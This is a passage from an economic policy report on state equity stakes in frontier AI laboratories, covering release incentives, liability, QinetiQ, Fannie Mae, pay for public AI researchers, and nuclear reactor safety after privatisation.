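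A seat on the board gives the state less control than it may expect. Directors normally owe their duties to the company and its shareholders as a whole, so a state-appointed director cannot simply put the public first. The state learns about decisions early and can argue against them, but it needs a board majority or a change in the law to overrule the other directors.

A profit cap limits what investors can earn and directs any further profit to others. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its non-profit parent, but abandoned the cap when it restructured in 2025. A cap may matter little for years, because it has no effect until the company has earned a great deal.

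A public wealth fund can hold any of these claims. Alaska's Permanent Fund, the usual model, invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Kalash wants governments to put AI stakes into a separate fund of this kind, so that the ministry that buys or regulates AI does not own the companies. The fund's votes would be capped or suspended, leaving it with a residual claim but almost no residual control rights. He would also rule out automatic rescues.

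### Belfield's allied partnership

Equity could also be part of a much larger public project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the US government, its democratic allies and the leading AI and chip companies train frontier models together. The proposal is based on the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin leads many subcontractors, and allied countries pay different amounts for different levels of access, technology and work.

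Belfield wants companies in the project because they hold most of the chips, data and skilled people. Nationalising them would mean either paying the market price, which he puts in the trillions of dollars, or seizing them against strong legal and political opposition. He thinks orders under the Defense Production Act would not be enough because the government needs active partners. He argues that companies will cooperate willingly only if they can profit from the models, since executives hold much of their wealth in shares.

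Allies have some bargaining power too. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of the chips, and Canada and France have plenty of electricity. If the United States excluded them, they could withhold some of these resources and try to build a laboratory of their own. Belfield considers this a poor second choice for them, partly because the East Asian allies depend on American defence.

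The partnership would begin with an agreement on funding, location and private partners. Its members would promise to buy the next generation of AI chips, build one cluster and train one frontier model, with outside testing throughout. If this pilot went well, they would invest in larger clusters. Later they would absorb the remaining private and national projects, perhaps by having chip makers sell their best products only to the partnership. Finally, they would make agreements with rival states, which could check on training at a single known site.

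Member countries could use the finished model through the partnership's servers. Or the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country and monitor them, much as inspectors follow nuclear fuel from an enrichment plant to power stations.

Belfield compares his plan with a purely private project and a purely national one. He ranks his own first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. He ranks the national project first for security and the private project first for feasibility, and he puts his own plan last on feasibility. These rankings are his judgements, which he offers as a contribution to an open debate.

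The allies' position is probably the weakest part of the proposal. Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions after informing and consulting the allies, who could leave if they were unhappy. But in June 2026 the US government placed restrictions on Anthropic that cut off foreign users. It lifted them after Anthropic gave an assurance that it had already made fixes, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake*. Even so, an ally deciding whether to pay for an American cluster would want stronger protection than a right to be consulted.

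The plan's last stages also conflict with the usual case for equity. Absorbing every rival would remove the pressure to rush, but also the competitors against which investors judge a company's costs and speed. Belfield himself notes that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

### Stakes the US government has taken

Earlier US governments typically bought into private companies during a war or a crisis. The second Trump administration has done so to support industries it favours, such as chips, critical minerals and nuclear energy. The Cato Institute counted stakes in 41 companies, CBS News reported in late November 2026. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* lists 43 announced deals totalling about $30 billion, although many of the quantum computing deals had not closed.

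The US government's stake in Intel is by far the largest of these holdings. In August 2025 the government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the company, using money Intel had expected to receive mainly as grants to build chip factories. Some reports give $11.1 billion, which includes $2.2 billion in grants that Intel had already received. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) describes the holding as passive, with no board seats. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

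The investment has been very profitable on paper. The shares were worth $61 billion at their peak in 2026 and about $41 billion after a sharp fall in the autumn. But Intel announced that, as part of the deal, the government would give up the terms that let it reclaim earlier grants or share in the profits from them. The government now gains if Intel's share price rises for any reason, but it has fewer contractual rights if Intel fails to do the work the grants were meant to pay for.

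Other deals give the government more control or a different kind of claim. The Pentagon paid $400 million for convertible preferred shares in MP Materials and received a ten-year warrant, which together amount to about 15% of the company. The golden share in U.S. Steel lets the government veto plant closures and some other decisions. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* explains that a January 2026 rule requires a share of the proceeds from certain AI chips sold to China to go to the Treasury. This gives the government income from Nvidia's sales without owning shares in the company.

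A government's influence over a company can exceed its formal rights. Nvidia's board removed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026 over alleged misconduct and reinstated him within two weeks, reportedly after intense lobbying by the White House. The government owned no Nvidia shares at the time. A state that can influence a board this way without owning shares may not respect the limits of a passive holding.

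Congress approved most of the US government's earlier company rescues, including those of 2008, and the government sold its shares once the companies had recovered. The administration took the recent stakes without new legislation, and they have no planned end. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told the *Wall Street Journal* that the portfolio has "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer". Democrats, who won control of Congress in November 2026, are expected to investigate the stakes in 2027.

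### Proposals and reports about AI companies

By the end of November 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced any sale or gift of shares to the US government. There was only a bill, a company proposal and a series of press reports.

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would create by far the largest public stake by taxing AI companies in shares instead of cash. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year from AI services, data centres, computing equipment or advanced robotics. Each would issue new shares until a public fund held half of every class, including any special founders' shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund.

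The tax would apply again whenever a company issued more shares, including shares for employees. To give a researcher one new share, the company would have to give the fund another, so the same award would dilute existing owners twice as much. This would make share pay more expensive, and share pay is one of the main reasons for having an equity-run laboratory.

Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose them from lists provided by congressional leaders, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The commissioners would appoint as many directors to each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. Those directors could put worker welfare, public safety and other stated goals ahead of profit without breaching their duties, which removes the usual legal obstacle to pursuing public goals through board seats. With exactly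 half the votes, the fund could block a proposal but not pass one alone.

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says the commissioners would use their votes to block decisions that hurt the public. The bill would allow Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year, or $350 billion if the fund were worth $7 trillion, which is a little over $1,000 per American. It isn't clear where this cash would come from, because the bill says the payments shall not require the fund to sell shares, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic makes a profit it could pay out as dividends.

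TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gives the bill virtually no chance of passing. It also notes that Norway's oil fund, which Sanders admires, limits itself to 10% of any listed company.

OpenAI made a milder proposal in April 2026, calling for a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and other businesses and might pay the returns directly to citizens. Anthropic's "digital dividend" would pay Americans from taxes on AI companies, so the state would own no equity in them.

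Reports of actual negotiations began in June. Reuters' *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports* relayed a claim by the news site NOTUS that senior officials had held early talks with AI companies about voluntarily giving shares to the government. Reuters could not confirm the claim, and NOTUS said Anthropic was not involved. A *Wall Street Journal* article, which Mint carried as *U.S. officials discuss taking financial stakes in AI industry*, also reported discussions among officials and said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pitched the idea in 2025.

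In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was discussing contributing a 5% stake, on the understanding that its main rivals would be asked to do the same. The shares would probably go into a fund like Alaska's, which SAN thinks would need an act of Congress. A 5% stake was worth about $43 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, and $62.5 billion at its November valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had a reason to offer a stake, since the administration was increasing its scrutiny of AI companies and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

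President Trump said "I might" when *TIME* asked him about the US taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He firmly rejected nationalising the leading laboratories in the same interview, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*.

India's government supplies computing power to domestic AI companies through the IndiaAI Mission, and Kalash cites reports that it could receive a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return. This would be closer to an ordinary investment than OpenAI's offer, because the state would exchange computing power that the company needs for shares.

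### When shareholders release too soon

Under most of these proposals, the public would receive money from AI companies but have little control over them. An example shows why that matters when a company decides whether to release a model.

Suppose a company can spend several more months testing a model, after which the project will certainly be worth 100. If it releases the model now, the project has a 90% chance of being worth 160 and a 10% chance of causing a disaster that leaves it worth nothing and costs people outside the company 1,000.

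Releasing now is worth 0.9 × 160 = 144 to shareholders on average, compared with 100 for waiting, so managers who hold shares will release. But releasing now also carries an expected harm to outsiders of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. Subtracting that harm leaves a value of only 44, so waiting is better for society.

| | Wait | Release now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 100 | 144 | Release |
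| Private shareholders, if the state passively owns half | 50 | 72 | Release |
| Society, if the harm is 1,000 | 100 | 44 | Wait |
| Society, if the harm is 10 | 100 | 143 | Release |

A passive state stake of 50% does not change the private owners' decision, because it halves both of the figures they compare. Early release also raises the value of the state's own shares from 50 to 72, so a fund manager who looks only at the portfolio will approve it.

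A voting stake could change the decision if whoever casts the state's votes takes the harm into account. A golden share that covered releases could also change it, even if it gave the state no part of the profit.

But caution can also be the wrong choice. If the harm to outsiders would be 10 instead of 1,000, the expected harm is only 1, and society gains 43 by releasing at once. A salaried manager who fears only dismissal will still wait, because his wage is the same either way and releasing the model gives him a 10% chance of losing his job. An official with a veto may reason the same way, because people will blame him for a disaster he allowed but will rarely notice a benefit he delayed.

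With these numbers, releasing now is better for society if the harm would be less than 440. Shareholders make the wrong decision when the harm is higher, and the frightened salaried manager makes the wrong decision when it is lower. Which of them does less damage depends on how often a frontier laboratory faces each kind of case.

A profit cap makes shareholders more cautious, but not in proportion to the harm a release could cause. If the cap limits their gain to 110, releasing is worth 99 to them, so they wait. They wait whether the possible harm is 1,000 or 10, because the cap reduces their reward for success without adding the harm to their calculation.

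### Liability, deferred pay and clawback

Liability addresses this problem most directly. If the company must pay for all the harm it causes, its shareholders face the same figures as society, so they wait when the harm is 1,000 and release when it is 10. The state doesn't need to own anything or judge each release in advance.

However, a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose it has 200 in other assets. A disaster would then cost its shareholders those 200, which lowers the value of releasing by only 20, to 124. That is still more than the 100 from waiting, so they release. They would wait only if they stood to lose more than 440. A government could therefore require a laboratory to hold enough capital or insurance, though insurers may refuse to cover the largest disasters. If the state instead protects the company from claims, as the Price-Anderson Act protects nuclear operators, releasing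 is again worth 144 to shareholders, compared with 100 for waiting.

Victims also have to show that the model caused their losses, which may be hard if a criminal used it to attack them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes this somewhat easier by treating software, including AI, as a product whose maker can be liable without being at fault. It compensates only individuals, so a power company whose network was damaged would have to rely on other laws.

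Deferred pay and clawback act on the managers. Deferred pay prevents a manager from selling his shares for years, and clawback lets the company or the state recover money already paid to him. Suppose he owns 1% of the company in the example. If he can sell right after a release, before anyone discovers the harm, releasing is worth 1.6 to him and delaying the release is worth 1. If he has to hold his shares until the outcome is known, releasing is worth 1.44. Deferral therefore removes the incentive to sell early, but he still gains more by releasing than by delaying.

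To do that, a clawback would have to take at least 4.4 from him after a disaster, more than four times what he would earn by waiting. It would have to include pay from earlier years, which he might already have spent. Unless the amount depended on the damage, a clawback that large would also discourage him from a release that would benefit society when the possible harm was small. Liability adjusts to the size of the harm, so deferred pay is more useful as an addition to it than as a replacement.

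### QinetiQ

Britain has tried giving managers equity in a defence laboratory. In 2001 the Ministry of Defence split its main research agency in two. About three-quarters of it became a company called QinetiQ, while the most sensitive work, such as defence against chemical and biological weapons, stayed with public employees. The American investment firm Carlyle bought about a third of QinetiQ in 2003 for £42 million, and managers and staff also received shares. In February 2006 the company listed on the stock market at a value of about £1.3 billion.

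The National Audit Office estimated in *The Privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007) that taxpayers had gained £576 million. The new owners had turned a research agency into a growing company, partly by buying American defence businesses. This supports the claim that equity encourages enterprise, although rising defence spending also helped, and nobody can tell how much the company would have grown under salaried managers.

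The managers did even better than the taxpayers. The ten most senior had invested about £540,000 in total, and their shares were worth £107 million, about 200 times as much, when the company listed on the stock market. The auditors thought this was far more than the ministry needed to offer to motivate them. They also criticised the ministry for letting the managers agree their share scheme with Carlyle while Carlyle was still negotiating to buy its stake. The managers were supposed to be helping the state get a good price, but they stood to gain if Carlyle paid less.

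Part of the company's value also came from the state. In 2003 the ministry gave QinetiQ a 25-year contract, worth more than £5 billion, to run its test ranges and evaluate military equipment. A government that sells an AI laboratory would probably promise it work or computing power too, and the buyer would pay little for that promise unless several bidders competed.

An AI laboratory would be harder to price than QinetiQ. OpenAI's valuation rose by almost half between March and November 2026, so a government that sold shares in such a company early in the year would have missed a large gain. To reduce this risk, a government could keep more of its shares until they had a market price, or reserve a right to part of the profit if the first buyers resold quickly. It should also decide what shares the managers will get before it talks to investors, rather than leave that decision to others.

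QinetiQ is less useful as evidence about safety. Its main customer was a ministry with its own scientists, who could judge much of the work. The ministry also kept a special share, which let it block transactions that threatened national security. A frontier laboratory's customers know much less about how it tests its models, and most of the people a bad release could hurt are not its customers.

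### Fannie Mae

Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, shows what can happen when investors believe the state will rescue a private firm. It began in 1938 as a government agency that bought home loans from banks so that the banks could lend again. A 1968 law turned it into a company with private shareholders but kept its public purpose, some tax exemptions and a credit line with the Treasury. The US president could appoint five of its 18 directors, who owed the same duties to shareholders as the other 13.

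Fannie Mae's bonds stated that the government did not guarantee them. Investors assumed the government would pay anyway and lent to the company at lower rates than to other private firms. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 1996 that Fannie Mae and its smaller counterpart, Freddie Mac, passed about two-thirds of the savings on to home buyers and kept the rest, about $2 billion a year.

Managers had strong reasons to make profits grow. Fannie Mae's chief executive earned about $90 million between 1998 and 2003, and more than half of it depended on earnings-per-share targets. In 2006 the company's regulator concluded that employees had manipulated the accounts to meet such targets. The regulator tried to recover about $115 million in bonuses from three former executives. They denied wrongdoing and settled in 2008 for about $31 million, but much of that was in share options that had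 become almost worthless, so the clawback recovered little cash.

When house prices fell, Fannie Mae had far too little capital to cover its losses. The government took control in September 2008 and eventually put in about $120 billion. In return, the Treasury received preferred shares and warrants for 79.9% of the ordinary shares. By 2019 Fannie Mae had paid the Treasury about $181 billion in dividends, more cash than taxpayers had put in. But for decades before the rescue, taxpayers had carried the risk without charging for it, while shareholders collected the profits.

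A frontier AI company could rely on the same kind of unspoken guarantee, especially if the government were a shareholder and the army used its models. OpenAI's chief financial officer suggested in 2025 that the government might back loans for data centres, although Altman later said the company did not want such guarantees. Sanders's bill would forbid the public fund to rescue an AI company, but Congress could still approve other money for a rescue, as it did for Fannie Mae.

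A state's promise not to rescue a company is hard to believe, so the state can instead reduce what a rescue would cost. It can require the company to hold more capital than Fannie Mae did and charge a yearly fee for any guarantee that lenders appear to rely on. It can also agree in advance that a rescue will wipe out the existing shareholders. The 2008 rescue did not wipe out Fannie Mae's shareholders, and their shares continued to trade.

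## Whether a public laboratory can hire and keep researchers

Shares in a laboratory can make its managers too willing to release a model, and they can leave taxpayers paying for a rescue. A government might accept both risks if the best researchers would not work without shares. Supporters of equity-run laboratories think these researchers would refuse, but supporters of public employment reply that some of them already work without shares.

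### The pay gap

Most white-collar employees of the US government are paid on the General Schedule. The law caps their pay at Level IV of the Executive Schedule, the scale for senior officials. The Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) lists that level at $197,200 for 2026. The cap already affects senior staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026) shows that the top three steps of the highest grade in the Dallas area all pay $197,200. A separate scale for senior scientists and specialists reaches $228,000.

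The Federation of American Scientists estimates that new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the cap in total pay (about $394,000 at the 2026 rate), and senior researchers at least five times the cap (about $986,000).

Other estimates are much higher. In July 2025, TechSpot, citing the *Financial Times*, put pay for senior AI research scientists at $3 million to $7 million a year. *Fortune* (2026) reported that OpenAI's share awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 staff of all kinds. These figures probably describe different people. Fewer than 1,000 scientists can build the most advanced language models, according to *Fortune*, and companies bid for them individually.

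| Post | Annual pay | Date | Multiple of the US cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US General Schedule, maximum | $197,200 | 2026 | 1 |
| US senior scientific post | $151,661–$228,000 | 2026 | 0.8–1.2 |
| UK AI Security Institute, most staff | £65,000–£145,000 (top about $195,000) | September 2026 | Up to 1 |
| New PhD at an AI company | About $394,000 | Estimate at the 2026 cap | 2 |
| Senior researcher, lower estimate | $986,000 or more | Estimate at the 2026 cap | 5 or more |
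| OpenAI employee, shares only | $1.5 million on average | 2025 | 8 |
| Senior researcher, higher estimate | $3–7 million | July 2025 | 15–35 |

The figures were even larger when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. At the offer price of $83 a share, holdings were worth an average of roughly $44 million per employee, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. A public laboratory doesn't have to match this figure when it makes an offer, because much of the gain came from a rise in the share price after people had joined. Staff who received options up to 2023, for example, can buy shares at an average of 52 cents. A researcher who joins today gets shares at today's value, and nobody knows whether they will rise.

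People who already work at the companies are harder to recruit. Their shares usually vest over several years, and they lose any unvested shares if they leave. In mid-2026 Anthropic had $26.8 billion of share awards that it had not yet counted as a cost, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. That is about $5 million per employee. Andrew Benson, whose firm tracks private-company shares, said that very few staff had left Anthropic and that employees understood what they could lose by leaving (International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*).

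The listing may also loosen this hold. Most staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and another 35% after the next results. Someone with several million dollars in the bank can afford to work for a public salary, so a greater number of experienced researchers may be open to a government job in 2027 than in any earlier year.

A state could also pay the market rate. Three hundred researchers at $5 million each would cost $1.5 billion a year, about what Anthropic spent on computing in two weeks of the third quarter of 2026. A government that could afford frontier-scale computing could also afford the researchers. The difficulty would be political, because each researcher would earn about twenty times the top rate on the Executive Schedule, the US federal pay scale that covers cabinet secretaries. For the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), the difficulty is money, because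 its private partners' yearly pledge would pay only a few dozen such salaries.

### Ways round the caps

US agencies can request higher pay for a post they consider critical. Unless the president approves more, the limit is $253,100 a year, the top of the Executive Schedule. NIST, the standards agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also hires outside experts by the day. Its normal scale stops at about $630 a day, but NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026) allows a higher rate to match someone's private salary if the agency documents the reason. Hiring by the day suits occasional advice better than running a research team.

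In a secondment, a researcher's home organisation lends her to the government but keeps paying her, so her pay does not have to fit the public scale. US agencies can borrow people this way from universities and some non-profits. AI companies could lend more experienced people, but they would be testing, or competing with, the employer they expected to return to. Company donations create a milder conflict of interest. Meta gave $1 million for a group of AI specialists to spend a year building tools for British public services, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*.

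A fixed term limits the income a researcher gives up by joining a public laboratory. Someone who could earn $1 million a year gives up about $1.6 million by working for two years at $200,000, and about $8 million by working for ten. But short terms increase turnover. A laboratory with 100 researchers who each stay two years has to replace 50 a year. A testing team might manage that, since many tests take weeks or months. It would be a serious problem for a team building large models, which needs to stay together for longer.

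Moving a laboratory outside the civil service lets it set its own pay but doesn't give it the money to pay more. In mid-2026 the Alan Turing Institute, a charity that is Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a two-year research post at £45,505 to £51,465 and a team leader post at £70,179 to £85,000. Civil servants at the AI Security Institute can earn far more. The salaries an outside operator can offer likewise depend on what its sponsor will reimburse.

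### The AI Security Institute as an employer

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best example of what a government can achieve with ordinary public employment. Its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, had 14 researchers in 2023, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. By mid-2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff.

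The AI Security Institute gets around the normal pay scale by adding a "technical allowance" to base salaries. *Control Red Team*, its job advertisement from September 2026, lists the top band as a base of £74,605 plus an allowance of £70,395. The institute also contributes 28.97% of the base to the employee's pension, about £21,600 a year at that level, but makes no pension contribution on the allowance. The state can therefore almost double the pay of people with scarce skills without increasing its pension contributions.

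The resulting maximum of £145,000 was worth about $195,000 in May 2026, almost exactly the American cap, so the cap can't be the only reason CAISI is so much smaller. CAISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. That would pay about 50 people at the cap, with nothing left for computing or pensions. The Federation of American Scientists is probably right that federal rules slow hiring. American researchers may have better-paid alternatives than British ones, but a larger budget and a faster hiring process might still help CAISI more than a higher salary cap would.

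The British institute has recruited well-known people. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its technology chief until September 2026, had led OpenAI's governance team. Many staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some of them call a "tour of duty", according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Nobody has published how many people have turned down the institute, so we can't tell from these examples how often its offers succeed.

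The job advertisement promises recruits several things that a company may not offer: early access to several companies' models, plenty of computing power, freedom from product deadlines and the chance to publish. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving also values the access to senior officials. He had expected to give up most of his technical safety research when he left DeepMind, and later called that view "a bad take". He still thinks some research is easiest inside an AI company, such as work needing reinforcement learning at full scale or complete access to the inner workings of the most capable models. A public laboratory could offer both only if the models it trained were at or near the frontier.

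Much of the institute's appeal to researchers also depends on companies giving it their models to test. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. If companies did this often, the institute would find it harder to attract people who want to study the newest systems.

There appears to be no public figure for the institute's turnover. Its parent department had about 100 joiners and 30 leavers in 2023/24, according to Parallel Parliament, but those figures cover everyone on the payroll. A few departures are public. Irving is leaving for family reasons and will start a non-profit research organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area. Peter Wallich, a senior adviser on AI risk, joined another non-profit, the Constellation Institute (GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving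 AI risks within the UK government*). Neither left for equity in a company, but two people are too few to show a pattern.

The AI Security Institute's leadership changed quickly in 2026. Adam Beaumont was interim director in May. Leung became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and in October the institute was inviting applications for research director. By 30 November, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were directors and had written the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

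Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, advise Europe to hire prominent scientists such as Irving because they attract other good people. By the same reasoning, when a prominent scientist leaves a laboratory, other researchers may leave too.

Public employees also face disruption from government reorganisations that have little to do with their work. A new British government abolished the institute's parent department in July 2026. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes about 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI" (Computer Weekly).

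Despite all this, the AI Security Institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. It was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. By February 2026, a research programme led by the institute had selected 60 outside projects on AI alignment and raised £27 million. When he called for a G20 agreement in November, the prime minister cited the institute's warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

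This is a strong record for an employer that pays a fraction of the market rate, but the institute earned it by testing and studying other developers' models. The institute doesn't train frontier models, and the companies don't tell it how they train theirs. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a government could hire the engineers who know how to keep a training run going on 100,000 chips.

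### Shares that recruits already own

Experienced recruits often own shares in the companies they are leaving. US law makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in official decisions that would affect their finances, so a researcher with OpenAI shares could not normally test an OpenAI model for the government. She might also have to stay out of tests on Anthropic's models, because a bad result for Anthropic could help OpenAI.

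A tester who owns shares in an AI company can sell them, stay out of work involving that company or ask for a waiver. Staying out is practical for an official who deals with a company twice a year, but not for a tester whose whole job concerns three or four companies. British civil servants have to declare such interests, and their department can tell them to sell.

Selling a stake in an AI company after joining a public body can be very expensive. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded the AI Security Institute and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and approaching $900 billion by May 2026. Hogarth said he had a mortgage and called the choice "expensive", though he thought it was right.

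Shares in a private company can also be difficult to sell, and a sale may bring a large tax bill. US officials who have to sell can often postpone the tax by reinvesting the proceeds in approved assets, such as government bonds. Anthropic's listing lets its staff sell on a public market, but many must schedule their later sales in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026). A government that needs to hire quickly might therefore have to keep a recruit away from Anthropic's models for some months while they still hold shares.

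Researchers who leave a company normally lose their unvested shares. The company could let them keep the shares, but they would then still depend on it for much of their wealth. US law generally forbids outsiders to top up a federal employee's salary, so a wealthy donor couldn't simply close the pay gap.

Federal rules also limit former officials' dealings with their old agency. A salary of $197,200 or more can make an employee "senior" under one such rule, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. These limits might deter a researcher who plans to return to a company that the agency tests.

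These conflicts are most severe for a laboratory that judges other companies' products. A laboratory that builds its own models has fewer, though staff could still favour a company when they buy chips or license a model. An outside operator's employees are not federal employees, so the state would have to put most of the rules in the contract. An equity-run laboratory wants its staff to own its shares, so the government would have to rely on people outside the company for an independent judgement of its models.

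### Experiments on pay and motivation

A government may worry that higher salaries will attract people who care more about money than about public service. Two field experiments tested whether they do.

In *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) studied a Mexican programme hiring development workers for poor areas. They chose at random which recruitment sites would advertise a higher wage for the same job. Applicants took reasoning and personality tests and answered questions about their wish to serve the public. The higher wage attracted more able applicants who were no less interested in public service. It also made people more likely to accept a job offer.

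*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment run with Zambia's government when it created a new type of community health worker. The researchers randomly assigned districts to recruitment posters that stressed either career prospects or service to the community. Everyone hired did the same job on the same terms, so differences in their work came from who had applied. Health workers who had answered the career posters visited more households, and children's health in their areas improved more. The career posters also attracted some applicants who cared less about helping others, but these were mostly weaker candidates whom the government didn't hire.

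Both results count against the idea that low pay helps find dedicated people. A public AI laboratory could probably pay more, or advertise itself as a good career step, without losing the staff who share its mission. Those staff may work hard for less than the market rate, as the theory of motivated employees predicts, but the laboratory still has to persuade them to join.

The experiments don't show how many frontier researchers would accept a fifth of their market pay, let alone a fifteenth. They involved jobs that many people could do, and the differences in pay and prospects were modest by comparison. No rival employer responded by raising its own offer. By contrast, when Meta tried to hire OpenAI's researchers in 2025, OpenAI reviewed its pay and contacted people who had offers. It is also easier to count a health worker's visits than to measure the quality of a researcher's safety work.

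Direct evidence about AI researchers is mostly anecdotal. The Federation of American Scientists says that many leading researchers in industry want university posts, despite much lower pay, because they would have more freedom. Sanders and Schneier (2026) write in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* that universities are already losing out to companies, and mention a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years to one person. Researchers may well be moving in both directions, but neither source gives a rate.

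Sam Altman said in 2025 that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers, although several researchers had left for Meta. Those who stayed were still very highly paid at OpenAI, so their decision doesn't show that they would work for a public salary. The British institute is better evidence because its staff did accept public salaries. It suggests that a government can assemble a good testing team without matching the value of private-company equity. There is no comparable case for a team that builds frontier models. However, some researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence went on to build private companies, which gives some reason to expect that a government would have trouble keeping such a team.

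### What EFAI's hiring could show

Once EFAI opens in 2027, its hiring will be a fairly direct test of whether good researchers will work without equity. As a state-owned non-profit, it may be able to set its own salaries but can't offer staff a share of its profits.

The most useful figure would be the share of job offers accepted by people who also have an offer from a leading AI company. A high acceptance rate among new graduates with no such offer would prove little. EFAI should also record how many researchers leave within two years and where they go. It would need to count separately those who leave to start companies, because the founding states want the laboratory to produce new companies.

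EFAI will make few offers each year, so it can estimate its acceptance rate only roughly. If it makes 50 offers and 25 people accept, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true acceptance rate runs from about 36% to 64%. EFAI could tell from one year of hiring whether almost everyone rejects its offers or about half accept, but it could not measure the effect of a slightly higher salary.

Candidates might also decline because of EFAI's limited computing time rather than its pay. EFAI could ask them why they declined. It could also copy the Mexican experiment and randomly vary its offers between recruitment rounds, with higher pay in some and more computing time in others. The case for equity-sized pay would be much stronger than it is now if candidates with offers from leading companies still refused when offered good computing access, but many accepted when offered higher pay.

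Britain may show sooner whether public pay is high enough to hire researchers. In October 2026 the government promised the AI Security Institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the institute uses part of it to hire more researchers at current salaries without lowering its standards, pay is not limiting public testing. If good candidates refuse and posts stay empty for months, the £145,000 salary ceiling is probably too low even for testing.

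## Which structure neglects safety and security

A laboratory can hire excellent testers and still give them too little time or computing power. In Hart and colleagues' model of ownership, a private owner keeps whatever he saves, so he cuts the kinds of quality that his contract doesn't specify. A public employee needs an official's permission to make the same cuts. Nobody has tested this prediction on AI laboratories, but economists have tested it, or something close to it, on nuclear reactors, prisons and nursing homes.

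### Reactors that utilities sold

Until the late 1990s, American utilities that owned nuclear reactors charged prices set by regulators. These prices covered the utility's costs and gave it a return on its investment, so customers paid for replacement power when a reactor stood idle. Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. An idle reactor cost these companies money. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a 2,000-megawatt plant loses $120,000 in sales for every hour it is shut.

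Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that operating performance rose by about 10% after the sales and accompanying industry mergers, mainly because outages became shorter. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) used more years of data and also found higher output at the sold reactors. Owners can shorten outages by managing them better or by skipping maintenance, so they might have raised output by compromising safety.

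Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at reactors that utilities had sold with the change over the same years at reactors they kept, which removes any trend that affected the whole country. Her measures were fires, workers' radiation doses, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction. All of them improved at the sold reactors relative to the others. Such events are rare, so her estimates are imprecise.

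Lei and Tsai (2019) questioned the methods and data behind results of this kind in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. After their corrections, the effect on emergency shutdowns was much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The most cautious interpretation is that selling the reactors did no visible harm to safety but may not have improved it.

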